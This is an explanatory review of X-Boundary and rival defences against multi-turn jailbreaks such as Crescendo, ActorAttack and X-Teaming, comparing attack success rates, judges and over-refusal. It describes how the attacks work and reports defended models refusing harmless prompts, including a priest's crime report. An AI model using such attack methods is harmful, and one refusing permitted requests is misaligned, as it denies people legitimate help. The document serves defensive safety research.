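They warn that X-Boundary shortens the models' output, which might affect reasoning indirectly, but their data are mixed. The Llama-based model's output was 15% shorter on AIME, 8% shorter on GPQA and almost unchanged on programming. The Qwen-based model's output was 17% longer on AIME and slightly shorter on GPQA and programming.

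### How hard were the tests?

ActorAttack generated the multi-turn questions behind the training data and was also one of the three test attacks. The data's designers had filtered it to avoid overlap with HarmBench, so the trained models had not seen the test requests, though they had trained on answers to questions of the same style. The other two attacks, RedQueen and Crescendo, are better tests of whether the protection generalises, and their success rates both fell sharply.

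A second overlap is that the HarmBench classifier selected the multi-turn harmful answers for the erase set and later judged whether ActorAttack and RedQueen had succeeded. The model trained with X-Boundary may therefore have learned to avoid answers that this classifier labels harmful, and a judge that misses different kinds of harm might count more attacks as successful.

Two of the three attacks also could not adapt to the defence. Lu and colleagues used prewritten ActorAttack questions and filled in RedQueen's fixed scripts, so the next message was the same whether the model had answered or refused. Ren and colleagues had already found that ActorAttack works better when it adapts to the target model's replies.

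Crescendo does adapt, but its results are the least precise. Every Crescendo score is an even percentage, which suggests about 50 test cases, so a difference of 2 points may be a single conversation. With 5 successes in 50, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is roughly 4% to 21%. The scores for the other two attacks are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests about 200 cases each. At that size, a rate of 16.5% has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also a weak attacker even in early 2025, and a stronger one might have found more successful attacks.

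The preprint of *X-Boundary* offers little support for the single-turn claim in the published abstract. Its only single-turn test of the four main models uses harmful requests without a jailbreak. X-Boundary cut compliance with these requests from 11.7% to 1.3% on Llama-3-8B and from 56.7% to 13.3% on Mistral. On Mistral, circuit breakers also cut compliance to 13.3%, and supervised fine-tuning cut it further, to 7.1%.

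All four over-refusal tests consist of single questions, so they don't cover harmless long conversations, where a defence against gradual attacks seems most likely to refuse wrongly. The sample conversations in *X-Boundary* show both good and bad behaviour. In one, Llama-3-8B answered five ordinary questions about mercury and its regulation, and refused only when the sixth message asked for instructions. In another, the user posed as a priest who had heard a confession about planned counterfeiting and wanted to report it. The model refused to help plan how to report the crime. Lu and colleagues present this as a successful defence, but a real priest might have sent some of the same messages.

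## How has X-Boundary fared outside its own paper?

At least two later papers, both with authors at Microsoft Research, have compared X-Boundary with other defences. In both, it made a Llama model much harder to jailbreak. One also measured over-refusal, on which X-Boundary did worse than its designers had reported.

### Two outside tests

In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 10,389 multi-turn jailbreaks, each two to six messages long. They fine-tuned small models to write attacks, tried the attacks on four open models and kept those that usually worked. They then used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to test X-Boundary and NBF-LLM, a defence that monitors risk over the course of a conversation. A single attempt succeeded 62.1% of the time with no defence, 24.0% with NBF-LLM and 18.1% with X-Boundary.

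Song and colleagues do not name the judge for this test. It was probably Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, because a companion test with that judge has the same 62.1% baseline. Llama Guard's verdicts matched human ratings on 92.6% of a sample of this model's replies, so the baseline is probably sound. Llama Guard may be less reliable on replies from a model trained with X-Boundary, because they can be gibberish.

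The test did not measure over-refusal or the effect of repeated attempts. On the full benchmark, allowing ten attempts instead of one raised the success rate against undefended Llama-3.1 from 68.2% to 93.8%. With X-Boundary, the single-attempt rate was 18.1%. The ten-attempt rate could be as low as 18%, if the same conversations succeed every time, or as high as 86%, if every conversation has an 18.1% chance on each attempt. The attacks were also fixed in advance and selected for success against undefended models, so an attacker who adapted to X-Boundary might do better.

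Both defences worked best on weapons, fraud and cyber intrusion. Attacks still succeeded most often in adult content, harmful speech and high-risk advice (medical or financial, for example). This makes sense for a defence that separates harmful from harmless text, because dangerous medical advice can read much like good medical advice.

Song and colleagues could not test X-Boundary on GPT-4.1-mini because the method needs access to a model's weights. NBF-LLM, which does not need that access, cut the attack success rate on that model from 71.0% to 19.4%.

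In the second, fuller test, reported in *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) retrained X-Boundary and several rivals on the same mixture of ordinary chats and attacks from five multi-turn methods. They used 3,738 test conversations in five sets, including MHJ, a set of jailbreaks written by people, with GPT-5 mini as the judge. They measured over-refusal with XSTest and XSB, another collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

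The table shows their safety scores converted to attack success rates. MUSE-D and MTSA are two earlier multi-turn defences. ShallowDefend is Ma and colleagues' own method, and the table shows the version that needs no judge during training.

| Model | Defence | Mean ASR | ASR on MHJ | XSTest refusals | XSB refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 40.1% | 62.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
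| | Supervised fine-tuning | 24.1% | 44.9% | 14.0% | 45.6% |
| | MUSE-D | 32.8% | 54.7% | 8.4% | 33.2% |
| | MTSA | 30.8% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 36.5% |
| | X-Boundary | 13.7% | 48.0% | 16.8% | 50.3% |
| | ShallowDefend | 9.6% | 41.5% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 53.9% | 77.7% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 40.1% | 64.4% | 17.6% | 40.9% |
| | MUSE-D | 14.3% | 38.5% | 20.4% | 40.9% |
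| | MTSA | 15.2% | 29.1% | 38.4% | 53.5% |
| | X-Boundary | 35.4% | 72.6% | 18.8% | 49.1% |
| | ShallowDefend | 6.6% | 24.8% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

On Llama-3.1, X-Boundary protected better than any of the earlier defences, but it was much more effective against familiar styles of attack. Attacks from the same five methods as the training data succeeded 2.1% of the time on held-out requests and 5.0% on requests from HarmBench, while the human-written jailbreaks succeeded 48.0% of the time.

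X-Boundary did poorly on Qwen3, partly because its retain loss grows with the length of the representation vectors while its erase loss does not. Ma and colleagues measured a typical length of 10 on Llama-3.1 and 182 on Qwen3. A shift of 1% of that length would therefore add about 0.1 to the retain loss on Llama-3.1 and 1.8 on Qwen3. With the original formula, the retain loss on Qwen3 outweighed the erase loss, and the harmful representations did not move.

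Ma and colleagues rescaled the retain loss to fix this, but X-Boundary still protected Qwen3 much less well than MUSE-D or MTSA did. Better settings might have helped. Lu and colleagues had used different weight schedules for the Qwen2.5 models that kept the retain weight low, which may have compensated for a similar imbalance. Settings that work on one family of models can't be assumed to work on another.

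X-Boundary did less well on over-refusal. On Llama-3.1, it raised refusals on XSB from 30.0% to 50.3%, more than supervised fine-tuning did. In the original experiments, supervised fine-tuning had caused far more over-refusal than X-Boundary.

The training data may explain some of this. The harmless half came from UltraChat, whose ordinary conversations presumably rarely touch on sensitive subjects. Lu and colleagues' ablations suggest that borderline harmless examples account for most of the reduction in over-refusal. Ma and colleagues say they had to supply X-Boundary's boundary examples for Qwen3 but mention no such change for Llama-3.1, so the Llama model may have been trained without them. A lack of boundary examples would not explain the result on Qwen3, which had them and still refused more than three times as often on XSB.

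### Harmful answers at the end of long conversations

X-Boundary relies on a model representing harmful and harmless text differently enough for training to push the representations apart. Two studies have examined whether models still do this in long conversations. Neither tested X-Boundary, but both are relevant to how far its training should generalise.

In the Microsoft study *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, the original circuit breakers lowered Crescendo's success rate only from 64.2% to 54.2%. The automated attacks covered ten harmful aims, with at most 20 scored attempts per aim on each model. Circuit breakers cut the success rate for one weapon-making request from 55.6% to 7.1%, but the rate for another rose from 52.9% to 62.5%, which could easily be chance with so few attempts.

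The researchers carried out five successful attacks by hand and studied the final, harmful reply in each to find out why the attacks worked. They trained classifiers, called probes, on the model's representations of 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single-turn examples. The probe for the circuit-breaker model classified held-out single-turn data with 99.9% accuracy.

The researchers then gave the model each harmful reply together with more and more of the conversation that had led to it. As the history grew, the probe tended to label fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful. The biggest drop usually came when they added the first earlier exchange. When they replaced the history with a direct request for the same content, the share of tokens labelled harmful rose sharply, although the reply was identical.

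Five conversations are a small sample, and the researchers chose them because they had bypassed the circuit breakers. That selection makes it likely that a probe trained on circuit-breaker data would classify the replies as benign, but it doesn't explain why the probe classified the same reply as harmful after a direct request. A more serious doubt, which the researchers raise themselves, is that the probe may respond to some other difference between single-turn and multi-turn text.

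If the result holds, it exposes a weakness in Lu and colleagues' decision to attach multi-turn answers to single-turn requests. That decision means X-Boundary is trained to disrupt those answers in the setting where they look most harmful. At the end of a gradual conversation, the same answer might have a representation that the training barely affects. Crescendo's low success rates in Lu and colleagues' own tests are evidence against this, but those tests used a weak attacker. Running the Microsoft team's automated attack against X-Boundary would be a much better test.

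Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, found more encouraging evidence in a larger study. They tested three open models with Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming, the last of which uses several AI agents to plan and adapt an attack together. Their training data paired 100 harmful aims with 100 harmless ones on the same topics, and they ran each attack method 20 times for each aim.

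For each attack, they subtracted the average representation of the harmless conversations from that of the harmful ones. This gives a direction in the model's representation space that can serve as a simple detector, because harmful messages should lie further along it than harmless ones. The detector separated the two groups better late in a conversation than early, and worked best when the model had the whole conversation rather than only the latest message.

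This is compatible with the Microsoft study. Husieva and Alvarez measured representations at the end of the user's message, while the Microsoft team measured the model's reply. Husieva and Alvarez also trained their best detector on multi-turn conversations, whereas the Microsoft team trained its probes only on single-turn data. Both results would make sense if a model represents growing harm in a form that single-turn examples do not reveal. A simpler explanation for the improvement over time is that later messages in an attack are often more explicit.

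The directions for Crescendo and ActorAttack were the most alike, while X-Teaming's was nearly unrelated to either. A detector built from one attack generally worked best on that attack but had some success on the others. A defence trained on ActorAttack's conversations should therefore work better against Crescendo than against X-Teaming. Lu and colleagues tested X-Boundary against ActorAttack and Crescendo but not X-Teaming, so their results may overstate its protection against unfamiliar attacks. Human-written jailbreaks succeeded 48.0% of the time in Ma and colleagues' test, which also suggests this.

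Husieva and Alvarez also found only a weak link between the direction for harmfulness and the one that separates successful from failed attacks, which they use as a rough measure of refusal. This matters for X-Boundary's separate loss, which relies on training to bring harmful text close to refusals, because it gives little reason to think that they start out close. The study is correlational, so it cannot show that changing any of these directions would stop an attack.

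### Other ways to defend a conversation

The most direct alternative is to train a model on refusals in multi-turn conversations. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with Ren and colleagues' ActorAttack-based training method. The training cut ActorAttack's success rate from 47.2% to 3.1%, but the paper's new attack, which was trained against the undefended model, still succeeded 28.3% of the time.

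MUSE-D trains a model to prefer safe replies to unsafe ones. In the same test, it cut the success rate of its designers' own attack from 51.6% to 6.3%, but ActorAttack still succeeded 30.8% of the time. Each defence worked best against the attack most closely related to its training data, much as one would expect from Husieva and Alvarez's results.

MTSA values a reply partly by what happens later in the conversation, an idea borrowed from reinforcement learning. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, MTSA cut the mean attack success rate on Qwen3 from 53.9% to 15.2%, but refusals on XSTest rose from 7.2% to 38.4%.

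ShallowDefend also uses reinforcement learning. Before each reply, the model writes a short assessment of the user's intent and a decision to comply or refuse. Training rewards it for making the right decision at the end of the conversation. Since the researchers know which training conversations are harmful, a simple rule can check the decision without a judge. ShallowDefend had the lowest attack success rates in the comparison, but it made both models refuse more harmless prompts than X-Boundary did. Removing the explicit decision while keeping the assessment reduced safety more than any other change the researchers tried.

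X-Boundary and these training methods change the model. NBF-LLM instead tracks risk across turns from outside the model, so companies can add it to models whose weights they do not control.

Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *D-Judge*, instead try to mislead the attacker. Many automated attacks use a judge to score each reply, then use the score to revise the next message. D-Judge rewrites the model's replies so that they keep their meaning but look more harmful to the judge, which makes an unsuccessful line of attack appear to be working. Across five multi-turn attacks on GPT-4o, this reduced the average success rate from 58.3% to 8.6%.

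Part of this effect comes from attackers stopping too soon. When Gong and colleagues let the strongest attack continue after it had received the maximum score, its success rate rose from 17.0% to 30.8%. D-Judge is also unlikely to stop attackers who prepare their messages on another model, since they do not need feedback from the defended one. X-Boundary does not depend on misleading the attacker, so the two could complement each other. Gong and colleagues found that D-Judge combined with ordinary circuit breakers was more robust than either alone.

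Constitutional adapters are small add-ons that change a model's weights or activations. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained them on synthetic conversations and stories based on the written principles Anthropic uses for its Claude models. They then subtracted the effect of similar training on text without ethical content. The training data included no jailbreaks or harmful requests, yet the adapters improved Qwen3.5-4B's defence against Crescendo and ActorAttack by about 30 percentage points. They also increased refusals of harmless prompts by 10 to 18 points. An operator can adjust the adapter's strength while the model is in use, for example after a suspicious message.

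In 2025, OpenAI introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5. It rewards the model for giving the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules, rather than teaching it to sort requests into ones to answer and ones to refuse. A borderline question can then receive general information without the dangerous details. OpenAI reported that this made models safer on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and more helpful overall. X-Boundary leaves less room for partial answers, because the model either answers or breaks off into a refusal or gibberish.

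### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

These figures don't show that D-Judge, at 8.6%, is better than X-Boundary, at 18.1%, because the tests used different models and attacks, allowed the attacker different amounts of effort, and had different judges.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, measured how much those conditions matter. They rebuilt five multi-turn attacks from interchangeable parts and ran them on the same 159 harmful requests. When they gave every attack the same limits on turns, retries and strategies, their ranking changed substantially, and some attacks lost much of their advantage. Changing the judge also altered the results, because judges apply different standards for when partial help counts as success.

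*MultiBreak* shows how much the choice of judge can affect the measured success rate of an attack. RedQueen's scripts succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini 6.2% of the time according to Llama Guard, but 58.2% according to GPT-4o-mini.

X-Boundary's scores are especially sensitive to the choice of judge. Ma and colleagues had six judges score the Llama-3.1 model's replies to the same attacks, which used harmful requests from the AdvBench collection. The attack success rate was 2.1% according to GPT-5 mini, 19.6% according to Llama Guard and 63.2% according to Qwen3Guard, another safety classifier. Qwen3Guard also scored most of the other defences harshly, but none worse than X-Boundary. One possible reason is that the two safety classifiers sometimes label gibberish as unsafe, while the other judges do not count it as a successful attack because it gives the attacker nothing useful, though Ma and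 colleagues do not test this.

X-Boundary's results can differ widely even on the same benchmark. In Song and colleagues' test on Llama-3.1, 18.1% of *MultiBreak*'s attacks succeeded against X-Boundary. Ma and colleagues retrained the defence and tested it on 500 of the *MultiBreak* conversations. Their attack success rate was 7.0% with GPT-5 mini as the judge and 27.7% with Llama Guard.

NBF-LLM's results vary even more. It cut the success rate of *MultiBreak*'s prewritten attacks on GPT-4.1-mini by almost three-quarters. In Gong and colleagues' test on GPT-4o, where the five attacks could revise their messages after each reply, it only lowered the average success rate from 58.3% to 50.2%. The different target models may account for some of that gap, but a defence can do well against fixed scripts, which both outside tests of X-Boundary used, and still do poorly against an attacker who adapts.
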